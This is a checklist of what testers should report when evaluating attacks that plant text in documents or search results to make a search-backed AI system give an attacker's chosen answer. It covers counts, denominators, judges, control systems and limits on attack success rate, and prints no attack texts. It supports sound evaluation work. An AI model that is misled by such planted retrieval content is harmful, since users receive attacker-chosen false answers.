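- The exact versions of the model and search software, the operator's instructions, the settings, and the date of each run.
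- The questions, the true answers and their source, and the attacker's answer to each question.
- The documents or search results that the system received, saved with each answer.
- The attack texts. If these are too dangerous to publish, the testers can share them on request under an agreement, as Chen and colleagues do.
- The number of different questions, the number of attacks and runs per question, and which questions share documents.
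- The counts of right answers, attacker's answers, other wrong answers and abstentions, with and without the attack, for each attack type.
- The denominator of every rate, including whether it covers all attacked questions or only those where the system retrieved the planted text.
- The result of the same attacks on a system that testers know to be weak.
- The judge's version and instructions, how many answers people checked, and how many errors they found in each direction.
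- The upper limit on the attack success rate, and how the calculation allows for reused questions.
- Who ran the test, who paid for it, and which cases they left out.
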